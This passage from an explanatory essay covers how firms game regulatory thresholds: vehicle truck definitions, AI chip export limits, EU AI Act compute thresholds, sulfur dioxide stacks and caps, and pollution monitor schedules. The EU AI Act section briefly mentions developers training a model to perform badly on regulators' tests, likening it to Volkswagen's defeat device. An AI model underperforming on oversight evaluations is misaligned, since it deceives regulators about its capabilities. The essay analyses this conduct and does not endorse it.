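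Chrysler hid nothing from the safety agency, NHTSA. Companies could even ask NHTSA about a design in advance. In one letter, the agency replied to a company that wanted to confirm that its vehicle, with removable seats and a flat floor, would count as a light truck. The Environmental Protection Agency applied a different rule and still treated the PT Cruiser as a car for pollution purposes.

The government later narrowed the definition. WardsAuto's *CAFE Changes Stir Debate* reported that the Cruiser would no longer qualify, and quoted the transportation secretary saying the new rules would "close loopholes that have long plagued the current system." Another letter from NHTSA mentions a requirement for three rows of seats that took effect in model year 2012. According to the Department of Energy, two-wheel-drive SUVs of 6,000 pounds or less stopped counting as trucks in model year 2011, but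 four-wheel-drive versions still counted.

After these changes, a company could keep a small SUV in the truck category by selling it with four-wheel drive. The new standards were also less strict for cars with a larger footprint, the rectangle between the four tires. Ito and Sallee cite an engineering study that predicted companies would respond to tighter standards largely by enlarging their cars' footprints.

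### Two limits on an AI chip

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) presents the changes as a national security measure. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) quotes the bureau as aiming to restrict China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications."

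Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, so the speed of training depends on how fast each chip calculates and how fast the chips exchange data. The rule set a limit for each. The limit for calculation was a score of 4,800, which is the number of operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the limit for data exchange as 600 gigabytes per second. Officials would normally refuse a license to sell a chip to China if it reached both limits.

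The main control covered only chips that reached both limits, so a company could escape it with a chip of any computing power by keeping the chip's connections slow enough. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* shows that the same rule had a lower category for chips that reached either of two much smaller limits. The drafters therefore knew how to write the stricter version. But requiring both limits had the advantage of sparing consumer graphics cards that calculate quickly but exchange data slowly.

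Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon released versions for China that fell below the second limit. The A800 appeared in November 2022 and the H800 the following year. They matched the A100 and H100 in computing score but had slower connections.

| Chip | Computing score | Data exchange (GB per second) | Score per mm² of chip | Main control, October 2022 | Controls of October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
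| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not covered | Not covered |

How much performance a buyer lost with the H800 depended on the software. Suppose each step of training on H100s takes 80 milliseconds of calculation and 20 of waiting for data. The H800 moves data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the H100's 900, so the wait grows to 45 milliseconds and the whole step to 125. The buyer then needs 25 percent more chips to do the same work in the same time. But most of that loss disappears if programmers can keep the chips calculating while the data moves. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, which rivaled leading American models on many tests,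 on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers had put a lot of work into overlapping calculation and data transfer.

### The 2023 redefinition and the H20

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the limit on data exchange, so a computing score of 4,800 was enough to put a chip under the main control. To stop companies from splitting a powerful chip into several smaller ones, the bureau added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 also came under the main control if its density was at least 5.92.

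According to Export Compliance Daily, a second tier below this one covered chips that scored from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips that scored 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of 2.9. A score 32 points higher would have put it in the second tier. Because the rules no longer counted data exchange speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second, which it had reduced on the H800. The H20 also had faster memory than the H100. It was a poor chip for training, with about 15 percent of the H100's computing score. But a model answering questions spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory, so the H20 could outperform the H100 on some of that work.

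In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory speed or interconnect speed. The 2023 rule had not covered these features. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mainly for chips it could no longer sell.

The US government then reversed its policy. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has the same computing score as the H100 and faster memory, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Under a January 2026 rule that put this into effect, the government considers applications case by case for chips with computing scores below 21,000 and memory speeds below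 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The H200's score is more than six times the H20's. Within nine months, the government had gone from blocking the H20 to considering sales of the H200. This happened because its view of what China should be able to buy had changed, not because engineers had found a new way around the rules.

### Smuggling and renting

Besides buying redesigned chips, Chinese developers have obtained computing power through smugglers, who ship the forbidden chips with false labels or through companies in other countries. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A government can reduce this kind of evasion with inspections and prosecutions, but these would not have affected the A800, which Nvidia sold openly.

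A Chinese company can also rent time on chips in a data center in another country, such as Malaysia. The controls mainly concern where a chip goes, and these chips never enter China. Renting is consistent with an aim of keeping chips out of Chinese hands, but not with an aim of limiting the training of advanced models, because a rented chip does the same work as a smuggled one. A lower performance limit would not address this, but a rule for the companies that rent out computing power might.

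### Was the weaker chip a failure?

A government may want its rival to have weaker chips rather than none. Sales to China pay for American research, and Chinese developers who can buy a decent American chip have less reason to help a Chinese chipmaker improve. On this view, a company that makes a chip just below the performance limit is obeying the rule, like a driver who stays just under the speed limit.

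Officials have supported both views. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cutoff and the chip enabled China to do AI, she would put it under export controls the next day. Later that month she said that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, though not the most powerful ones. Her successor, Howard Lutnick, argued in July 2025 that selling China less advanced chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology.

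The evidence is clearest for the A800 and H800. Export Compliance Daily quotes the bureau's explanation that the 2023 change was needed to cover chips that fell below the old limits but were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications." The bureau came close to admitting that the first rule had missed its aim, but it gave this explanation a year later, when officials may have wanted more than they had in 2022.

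The H20 is a harder case. By 2023 the bureau had seen Nvidia design two chips to fit below a limit and could expect a third, yet it set new limits that left room for one. It may have meant to allow a chip that was weak at training, or it may have overlooked how much memory speed would matter.

Drafts and internal emails from 2022 and 2023 would help settle the question if they showed which chips officials expected to remain on sale. So would comparing the cost of training the same model on H100s, H800s and H20s. If using H800s added only a few percent to the cost, it is hard to believe that officials designed the rule for so small an effect. If it doubled the cost, the rule did much of what they wanted even though Nvidia had adapted to it. Sales figures alone can't distinguish these possibilities, because Nvidia would have sold a lot of chips either way.

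### A line drawn in training computation

Laws on AI developers have thresholds too. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk." It presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, meet stricter cybersecurity requirements and accept closer oversight.

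By a common rule of thumb, training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, though users would probably notice little difference between the two models.

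In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) catalogue ways a company might reduce its duties under the EU AI Act. They call such conduct "avoision," a blend of avoidance and evasion. They include only strategies that comply with the letter of the Act, run against its intent, and make economic sense for the company.

They sort the strategies by how much of the Act a company escapes. The most ambitious would take a product outside the Act altogether. The Act defines an AI system partly by its autonomy, so a company might have an employee relay each of the system's recommendations and argue that a person is making the decisions. People tend to rely too much on automated advice, so the risk to the public might hardly change.

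Other companies might claim an exemption. The Act excludes systems built solely for scientific research, and it relaxes some duties for open-source models. A company could label commercial work as research, or release a model under an open license while withholding what others would need to use it.

With the remaining strategies, developers accept that the Act applies but aim for a category with lighter duties. One such strategy, which Yew and colleagues call FLOP-gaming, is to stay below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations without giving up much capability. A developer can do this through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a large model, which it keeps for internal use, and 5 × 10²⁴ to train a small one, which it sells. Training the small model takes only half the operations allowed under the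 threshold, but much of its ability comes from the large one. A developer could also spread training over many organizations' machines, which would make the total hard to measure.

The Act has some defenses against this. Under its preamble, the computation used to generate synthetic training data counts toward the threshold, which would include at least some of what the large model does for the small one. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the stricter category because of its capabilities. Like the economic substance doctrine in tax law, this power makes designing a product around a threshold less useful.

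One strategy on the list, training a model to do badly on regulators' tests, seems to fail the first criterion. Yew and colleagues suggest that developers might do this, and they compare it with Volkswagen's defeat device. That device broke the law, and a developer that secretly weakened its model for an official test might well be breaking the law too. Publishing only the least alarming of several honest test results is closer to what Yew and colleagues had in mind.

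### Predictions and cases

Yew and colleagues present these strategies as hypotheses. They say there was little documentation of companies using them because the Act was new, and they rely heavily on precedents from other fields. For example, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants that had similar traits but fell outside the definition. This precedent shows that companies can respond to a definition this way, but not that AI developers are doing so.

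A company's incentive to avoid the Act may also be modest. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models. That is a lot for a small company, but the largest training runs cost tens of millions, and a developer would hardly accept a noticeably worse model to save €400,000. It might accept one to avoid delay or to keep information secret from regulators. The burdens of delay and disclosure are harder to estimate, and they matter more to the prediction.

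Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, is a possible case. Its license bars companies based in the EU and people who live there from using the family's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. This excludes them from every Llama 4 model Meta released, since all are multimodal. The license distances the models from the European market, as Yew and colleagues predicted some companies would do. But the EU's privacy law may have been a stronger reason than the AI Act. The second criterion may also not be met, because Europeans who don't get the product don't face its risks. This is less clear because the license does let people in the EU use products that others have built with the models.

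California's law on advanced AI, signed in September 2025, places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. As with the first chip rule, a company escapes those duties by staying below either threshold. The law includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't get below $500 million by moving its model into a small subsidiary. Computation used in later training of the same model also counts toward the 10²⁶ threshold.

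The method used on Japanese cars could in principle show whether developers are designing models around these thresholds. If they are, an unusual number of models should have training compute just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Ito and Sallee could look for such clusters because the Japanese government published the weight of more than a thousand cars a year. But only a few companies train models near these thresholds, and many of them keep their totals secret. A developer could also stop at 9 × 10²⁴ operations because it had run out of money or data.

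## Sulfur dioxide: tall chimneys under one rule, real cuts under another

The industries in the cases so far differ in many ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a rule's design. American coal-fired power plants allow a closer comparison, because one industry faced two rules on the same pollutant. In the 1970s the law limited the concentration of sulfur dioxide near the ground, and power companies built taller chimneys. From 1995 the law limited the total tons emitted, and the companies burned cleaner coal and installed equipment that removes sulfur from smoke.

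### A limit at ground level

The sulfur in coal becomes sulfur dioxide (SO2) when the coal burns, and this gas can cause or worsen lung disease. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA sets a maximum concentration of SO2 in outdoor air, and ground-level monitors show whether an area meets it. Each state then sets an emission limit for each large plant, using a model that predicts how much of the plant's smoke will reach the ground.

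A taller chimney, or stack, releases the smoke into faster winds, which spread it out before it comes down. In the simplest textbook model, the highest concentration on the ground is proportional to the plant's emissions divided by the square of the height at which the smoke levels off. Suppose a plant emits 100 tons a day, its smoke levels off at 400 feet, and this concentration is twice the limit. The company can comply by cutting emissions to 50 tons a day or by building a stack that raises the smoke to about 570 feet. If the stack raised the smoke to 800 feet, the plant could emit 200 tons a day and still meet the limit.

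Some plants complied by cutting emissions only when the weather trapped smoke near the ground. A National Academies chapter describes plans for the Kingston plant of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company. The TVA expected the plant to need such cuts on 55 days a year with its nine stacks of 250 or 300 feet, and on no days with two 1,000-foot stacks.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports in *Air Quality* (2011) that the United States had two stacks taller than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. The tallest at a coal plant, in Rockport, Indiana, is 1,038 feet high. Reducing emissions instead was expensive. GAO cites an estimate of $107 million to $165 million to fit a typical plant with controls for SO2 and two other kinds of pollutant.

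Tall stacks made the air near the plants cleaner, so whether they defeated the law depended on its purpose. In 1974 a federal appeals court concluded that Congress wanted lower emissions. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Tall Stacks Versus Scrubbers*, the court let states count the spreading of smoke only if their emission limits would meet the standard without it, or if limits that strict were not feasible.

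Congress settled the matter in 1977 by removing the reward for extra height. The provision, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, requires states to ignore any part of a stack that exceeds "good engineering practice," roughly the height that stops nearby buildings or hills from dragging the smoke down. If that height is 600 feet and the company builds to 800, the state calculates the plant's limit as if the stack were 600 feet tall. A plant also gets no credit for cutting emissions only in bad weather. The EPA may not, however, forbid a stack because of its height.

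The change took effect slowly. The EPA did not finish its rules for calculating the permitted height until 1985, and a court largely upheld them in 1988. GAO lists 59 tall stacks still in use in 2010 that entered service from 1970 to 1977, and 101 that entered service from 1978 to 1985. Companies had probably planned some of the later stacks before the law changed.

States gave GAO the permitted height for 48 tall stacks built since 1988. Nineteen were exactly that tall. Although this resembles the bunching of English houses at nine windows, it doesn't show that companies were chasing credit, because the permitted height is also supposed to be the one that good engineering requires. Seventeen stacks were taller, and 15 of those replaced older stacks when plants installed pollution controls.

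### Where the sulfur went

The encyclopedia entry *Tall Stacks* explains that the longer sulfur dioxide stays in the air, the more of it turns into acid, which falls as rain or snow. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) concludes that acid rain resulted largely from companies complying with the 1970s standards. It reports that utilities built more than 400 tall stacks and that the sulfur came down tens or hundreds of miles away.

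The experts GAO interviewed were more cautious. They agreed that tall stacks generally carry pollution farther, but they could not separate the effect of height from the effects of weather, the temperature and speed of the smoke, and the total amount emitted. Shorter stacks would have changed where the sulfur landed but not how much the plants emitted.

### A cap on tons

By the late 1980s, many Americans feared that acid rain was damaging forests and lakes. In 1990 Congress set out to cut annual SO2 emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. From 1995 the new program covered the 263 most polluting coal-fired generating units. From 2000 it covered about 3,200 units at nearly all the fossil-fueled plants in the continental United States and capped their combined emissions at 8.95 million tons a year.

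The government gave the plants permits called allowances, and a plant needed one for each ton it emitted. A plant could sell its spare allowances or save them for later years.

Suppose two plants each emit 10,000 tons and receive 6,000 allowances. The first can cut emissions for $150 a ton and the second for $600. If each cuts 4,000 tons, the total cost is $3 million. But the first plant could cut 8,000 tons for $1.2 million and sell its 4,000 spare allowances to the second for $300 each. The sale covers the first plant's cost, and the second pays $1.2 million instead of $2.4 million. Combined emissions are 12,000 tons either way.

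Coal plants had to install instruments in their stacks that continuously measure SO2 concentration and gas flow. Multiplying the two gives the tons emitted. Building a taller stack or waiting for a windy day doesn't lower that figure.

A plant without enough allowances owed an automatic fine of $2,000 for each excess ton. At the EPA's 2004 auction an allowance cost $273, far less than the fine. The price rose above $1,200 in 2005 but soon fell. The fine rises with inflation, and PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025) puts it at about $5,050 for 2025.

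### How much the program achieved

SO2 emissions from power plants fell 36 percent, from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while coal plants generated 25 percent more electricity. Emissions reached the long-term goal of 8.95 million tons in 2007 and fell to 5.1 million by 2010. Schmalensee and Stavins report that compliance was nearly 100 percent.

The compliance figure comes from the plants' own monitors, so it can't rule out manipulation. But it agrees with separate air measurements that had no effect on any plant's allowances. EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2024) shows that concentrations of sulfate particles, which form from SO2, fell 51 to 84 percent in eastern regions between 1989–1991 and 2020–2022.

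The program accounts for only part of the fall in emissions. Coal from the Powder River Basin, in Wyoming and Montana, is cheap to mine and low in sulfur, but most coal plants are far to the east. After the government stopped setting rail freight rates, the average cost of shipping this coal to Midwestern plants fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Some plants switched to it simply to save money, and emissions at the plants the program later covered were falling before the program began. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about one third of the reductions in the early years to rail deregulation and two thirds to the program.

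Later reductions are harder to credit to the cap, because the government added stricter rules. By 2012 the cap had almost stopped limiting emissions, and an allowance sold for 56 cents at the EPA's auction. The EPA reports perfect compliance in 2022, when emissions were 852,000 tons, less than a tenth of the cap. That is weak evidence of how well the program would work if companies still wanted to emit more than it allowed.

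Schmalensee and Stavins put the program's cost at $0.5 billion to $2 billion a year. Estimates of the savings from trading range from 15 to 90 percent, depending on the alternative rule used for comparison. Cheap coal would have lowered the cost of some of these alternatives too, so trading may account for less of the savings. But a rule requiring every plant to install scrubbers, which remove SO2 from smoke, might have kept companies from using the cheap coal instead. Among the first 263 units, 52 percent mainly switched to low-sulfur coal or blended it with their usual coal, and these units accounted for 59 percent of the reductions. About 10 percent installed scrubbers, which accounted for another 28 percent.

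### Why the companies made real cuts

The program measured tons of sulfur dioxide emitted, which was close to what Congress wanted to reduce. Acid rain depends on how much sulfur goes into the air, so a plant that emitted fewer tons also did less harm. A monitor on the ground, by contrast, detects only the pollution that comes down near it.

Because the instruments ran all the time, a plant also had no test to prepare for. Volkswagen's software could pass a test by running the engine cleanly only during the half hour on rollers, but a power plant that cut its emissions for half an hour would save only half an hour's worth of allowances.

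Honest compliance was also cheap, which would have helped even with a worse measure. In the earlier example of a plant under an emissions limit, abatement cost *a*², tuning cost *t*²/3, and true emissions were 90. Suppose cleaner fuel cuts the cost of abatement to *a*²/10. The cheapest way to lower the reading by 40 units is then about 31 units of abatement and 9 of tuning, and true emissions fall to about 69. The plant tunes less because abatement is cheaper, even though tuning is no harder than before.

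These features all arrived within a few years of each other, so the comparison with the 1970s can't show how much each contributed. Cheap coal was probably not enough by itself, since the railroads account for only a third of the early reductions.

### What the cap missed

Each allowance let any plant in the country emit one ton of SO2, whether the wind carried it over a city or out to sea. Some people feared this would concentrate emissions in a few places. Schmalensee and Stavins report that the program created no significant hot spots, but they cite research suggesting that it could have done more good by weighting each ton by the damage it caused. For example, a plant whose emissions did three times as much harm per ton as another's would need three allowances per ton instead of one.

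The allowance market later collapsed because of a dispute over where plants were polluting. In 2005 the EPA issued a rule that would have tightened the cap while still allowing trade between states. North Carolina and others sued, arguing that the Clean Air Act requires each state to stop emissions that prevent another state from meeting air quality standards. A company that buys allowances from a distant plant may still be polluting the state next door. A court struck down the rule on July 11, 2008, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day. The court later let the rule stay in force while the EPA wrote a replacement, which sharply limited trading between states.

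The cap was also far too loose. Lakes and forests recovered more slowly than scientists had expected, so the benefits for nature were small. But researchers learned during the 1990s how badly fine particles, including those formed from SO2, damage human health. The program's estimated benefits are $59 billion to $116 billion a year, more than 95 percent of them from better health. The allowance price, in effect a public shadow price, also showed that further cuts would be cheap. The law gave the EPA no power to tighten the cap in response to either discovery.

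### Monitors that run one day in six

The EPA also sets limits for fine particles in outdoor air, but many of the monitors that check them do not run every day. Technicians have to collect the filters and send them to a laboratory. According to EPA figures from 1993, a site costs about $21,000 a year if it runs one day in six and $41,000 if it runs daily. The EPA publishes the calendar of monitoring days before the year begins.

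*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare monitored days with the other five days of each six-day cycle, around 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning, and its instruments estimate the amount of particles in the air from how they scatter and absorb sunlight. Because a six-day cycle falls on every day of the week in turn, ordinary weekly routines can't explain a difference between monitored and unmonitored days.

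Particle pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days. It stayed level for five days and dropped on the sixth, when the monitor ran, much as foreign banks' borrowing dropped on the last day of each quarter. Zou found no such gap around sites with daily monitoring. When a site that ran one day in six closed, the gap there disappeared because pollution rose on the days the monitor would have run. This suggests that someone had been reducing pollution on those days, not just shifting it to other days.

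The gap was much larger than average where the limit was close to binding. It exceeded 7 percent when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual standard of 15 micrograms per cubic meter. Zou found no gap when the level was far below the standard.

A gap of that size could change a county's legal status. Suppose the air contains 15.5 micrograms on unmonitored days and 7 percent less, or 14.4, on monitored ones. The county's recorded average of 14.4 would meet the standard even though the true average, 15.3, exceeds it.

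Local governments appear to contribute to the gap. The EPA judges whole counties, not individual factories, and a county that fails can lose federal highway money and must impose stricter rules on its industry. Local officials also know how bad last month's readings were, which factory managers usually don't. Many cities issue warnings when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and use less energy. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings and found that cities were 10 percent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. But the schedule influenced only about 100 of them, so the warnings can explain only a small part of the gap.

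Industry may account for some of the rest. Large gaps were more common in counties with many makers of wood products, whose plants run at about 60 percent of capacity and so have room to shift production between days. Coal-fired power plants often run around the clock, and shifting their production would be expensive. But the satellite can't distinguish one factory's smoke from another's, so Zou could not tell which businesses cut back.

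A random schedule would remove the advance notice in principle, but technicians need to know when to change the filters, and local officials might tell the polluters. More frequent monitoring is simpler. Around sites that ran one day in three, the gap was less than 0.3 percent and too small to distinguish from zero, although Zou found a response at some of those sites that were far from a daily monitor. Running all the roughly 600 sites on a one-day-in-six schedule every day instead would cost about $12 million more a year.

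Even a daily monitor can miss high-pollution days if the people judged by its readings can switch it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to shut down when local governments had issued air quality alerts based on their own forecasts. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. A coal plant in the SO2 program has little to gain from switching off its monitor, because the rules require missing hours to be filled in with estimates that get higher the more often the monitor is out of service.

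## What the cases share and where they differ

Most of the firms satisfied the measure but left part of the aim unmet. The exception is the power companies that cut their sulfur emissions under the cap. *The Dialectics of Bank Capital* (Gerding, 2017) distinguishes the capital that regulation requires from the effective capital a bank holds after arbitrage, and the table applies the same distinction to each case. The table omits the computation thresholds for AI developers because nobody has yet documented how companies respond to them.

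| Case | Aim | Measure | Main response | Lawful? | Gap between measure and aim | Repair | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduits | Capital to cover loan losses | Loans on the balance sheet | Moved loans to conduits, with "liquidity" guarantees | Yes | No capital where $100 million of loans needed $8 million | Consolidation and a higher charge on guarantees | For conduits, yes, but banks found other routes |
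| Trust-preferred securities | Owners' money at stake | Tier 1 capital | Counted a form of debt as capital | Yes | Up to about a quarter of the total | Phase-out from 2010 | At larger banks |
| Internal ratings | Capital that matches risk | Banks' own default estimates | Reported low estimates | No fraud alleged | 1.8% predicted, 2.6% actual | Minimum estimates and an output floor | Too early to say |
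| Quarter-end repos | Less borrowing | Balance sheet on one day | Shrank for that day | Yes | About $170 billion | Daily averages | Partly |
| Window tax | Tax according to wealth | Number of windows | Bricked up windows | Yes | 18.8% of houses had nine windows, 4.2% had ten | Lower threshold in 1761 | No, owners stopped at seven |
| Profit shifting | Tax on profit where firms earn it | Profit booked in each country | Paid royalties to havens | Mostly | 36% of foreign profits in 2015 | New residence rules, then a minimum tax | Residence rules no, minimum tax partly |
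| Volkswagen | Low NOx on the road | Laboratory test | Wrote software that recognized the test | No | Up to 40 times the standard | Unpublished and on-road tests | Largely |
| Fuel use ratings | Less fuel burned | Laboratory test | Prepared cars for the test | Mostly | 9% in 2001, 42% in 2015 | New test cycle | Gap fell to 8%, then grew to 14% |
| Plug-in hybrids | Less CO2 | Assumed share of electric driving | Sold cars that drivers seldom plugged in | Yes | Emissions 3.5 times the official figure | Lower assumed share | Too early to say |
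| Japanese cars | Less fuel burned | Fuel economy for a given weight | Added weight | Yes | About 110 kg on a tenth of models | New weight steps | No, cars moved to the new steps |
| PT Cruiser | Less fuel burned | Definition of a truck | Fitted a flat floor and removable seats | Yes | Target of 20.7 mpg, not 27.5 | Narrower definition | Partly |
| AI chips | Less advanced computing in China | Computing score and connection speed | Slowed the connections | Yes | Same computing score as the banned chip | Dropped the speed limit and added a density measure | Until the H20 |
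| Tall stacks | Less sulfur in the air | Concentration near the ground | Built higher | Yes | Not measured | No credit for extra height | Slowly |
| Sulfur cap | Less sulfur in the air | Tons leaving the stack | Burned cleaner coal, fitted scrubbers | Yes | Small, though location did not count | None needed against gaming | Compliance near 100% |
| Particle monitors | Clean air every day | Air on one day in six | Cut pollution on that day | Unclear | 1.6% on average, over 7% near the limit | Daily monitoring | No gap at daily sites |

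Volkswagen's software is the only main response in the table that clearly broke the law. The gaps are in different units, so they can't be used to rank the cases, but the fixes are easier to compare. When governments moved a threshold, such as the number of windows or the weight of a car, firms or households mostly clustered at the new one. Governments did better when they changed what they measured, as with daily monitoring and the on-road test. Trust-preferred securities are an exception, because regulators removed them from the list of what counted.

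### Five kinds of response

Some firms moved the regulated activity outside the rule's reach. Banks put loans in conduits, multinationals booked profits in Bermuda, and Chinese developers rented chips in Malaysia. Similarly, tall smokestacks carried sulfur beyond the reach of the local monitor. A fix has to cover the activity wherever it moves. American accountants did this by asking who ran a conduit and who gained or lost from it, regardless of who legally held the loans. The minimum tax does it by letting one government tax what another leaves untaxed.

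Relabeling leaves the activity where it was but gives it a name subject to looser requirements. Firms presented guarantees against losses as liquidity guarantees, debt as capital, and a small car as a truck. A regulator can remove the reward by treating both labels alike, or apply an anti-avoidance standard based on the activity's substance. Treating both labels alike is a problem when they mark a real difference. Some liquidity guarantees covered only a temporary shortage of buyers, and the higher charge applies to those too.

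Looking at substance doesn't help when a firm really changes the attribute the rule depends on. A Japanese car that gained 20 kg to reach 1,520 kg really was that heavy. The government can instead stop basing the rule on that attribute or make each unit of it matter less. In the earlier example, the added 20 kg gained the company 2.4 km per liter against its target. If the target's 2.5 km per liter drop had been spread evenly over 250 kg, the same 20 kg would have gained it only 0.1. A smooth slope therefore removes nearly all the reward for crossing a threshold, but it slightly rewards every added kilogram at any weight.

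A firm can also change its behavior only while it is being measured. Volkswagen's cars limited their emissions during laboratory tests, and foreign dealers shrank their balance sheets for the last day of the quarter, when their leverage was measured. Engineers did the same thing lawfully when they taped over the door gaps of test cars. Regulators can counter this by measuring continuously, or at times and in ways that the firm can't predict.

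Finally, a firm may report a measurement that favors it, as German banks did when they estimated their borrowers' chances of default. Continuous reporting would only have produced low estimates more often. Someone else has to take the measurement, or check the firm's report against a number that is expensive to distort, such as the interest rate on the loan. The sulfur program instead makes missing readings costly for the plant.

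Regulators may have to change two rules to stop one scheme. For example, a conduit moved the loans off the balance sheet and relabeled the guarantee, so regulators had to change both the accounting treatment and the charge for guarantees.

### Kane's regulatory dialectic

The economist Edward Kane called this sequence the "regulatory dialectic." In *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, Kane (2012) borrows the scheme from Hegel. A rule that burdens firms is the thesis, their ways of shedding the burden are the antithesis, and the authorities' new rule is the synthesis, which becomes the next thesis. Kane holds that this process never settles. Firms avoid rules and lobby quickly while governments respond slowly, so regulators "will always be playing from behind."

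Kane had earlier hypothesized, in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, that the difference in speed arises because bank managers adapt more efficiently than the several agencies that compete to supervise them. When technology and prices change fast, the managers respond before the agencies do, and the rules can be overwhelmed.

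In these cases, rules lagged behind firms' workarounds. Nvidia's A800 appeared one month after the October 2022 chip rule, and the US government took a year to restrict it, which is relatively fast for a government. Tall smokestacks multiplied after 1970, but Congress didn't act until 1977, and the EPA finished its stack height rules in 1985. German banks' default estimates were too low from 2008, and the European floor on those estimates began to apply in 2025.

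Kane's claim that the game never settles is harder to test, because it has no time limit and any quiet decade might be a pause. A narrower question is whether faster regulators would settle it. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the rule requires to breaking it openly, and learn from experience which one pays. Under a fixed, machine-readable rule, 41.1 percent of firms ended up just inside the legal line. When the regulator kept revising the threshold and the number of audits, the share was 40.9 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. An index of harm to consumers fell slightly, from 0.202 to 0.194.

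In another version, which did better, the regulator varied its audits at random and also stepped in when it saw signs of actual harm, without raising the expected number of audits. The share just inside the line fell to 38.0 percent and the harm index to 0.177. In a smaller set of runs, removing the checks on harm raised the index to 0.197, but removing the random element hardly changed it.

He invented the payoffs, so the simulation shows only what follows from his assumptions, not how often real firms behave this way. The simulated firms were also less law-abiding than the firms in the table. Even with high penalties, they chose open violation 48.5 percent of the time under the fixed rule.

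The sulfur cap is better evidence that a regulator's speed is not decisive. The law gave the EPA no power to tighten the cap, so it was about as slow as a regulator can be, yet power companies still did not find a way round the cap. Sulfur is a physical substance and harder to rearrange than a contract, but that is not enough to explain why the cap held, because people found ways round rules on windows, cars and chips, which are also physical.

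The cap differed from the other cases because it left little room for any of the five responses. From 2000 it covered nearly every fossil-fueled power plant in the continental United States, and a plant can't move abroad to escape it. Plants could not relabel a ton of sulfur dioxide to make it count for less. The cap did not depend on an attribute such as height or weight, and instruments measured emissions continuously. The plants operated their own monitors, but separate air readings supported their figures. Real cuts were also cheap, which may explain part of the cap's success.

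Kane's comparison of a regulated firm to a child under parental rules fits this outcome. The child's mixture of compliance, avoidance and evasion depends on how much the child dislikes the required behavior and how burdensome the alternatives are. The cap made compliance cheap and avoidance difficult, so the companies complied. On this reading, the cycle continues only as long as avoidance is the cheapest choice. Lawmaking continued after 1995, but it was driven by health research and lawsuits between states rather than by avoidance.

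Banking, tax and chip regulators can't simply copy the design. Although an instrument in a smokestack can measure tons of gas, no instrument can measure the loss a bank will suffer in the next recession or identify the country where a search engine's profit really arises. Regulators in these fields have to use substitute measures, and firms can exploit each one.

### Rules and standards

Where no good measure exists, a government can forbid something without defining it exactly in advance. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. "Drive no faster than 20 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a safe speed" is a standard. Kaplow treats the amount of detail separately, since either can be simple or elaborate.

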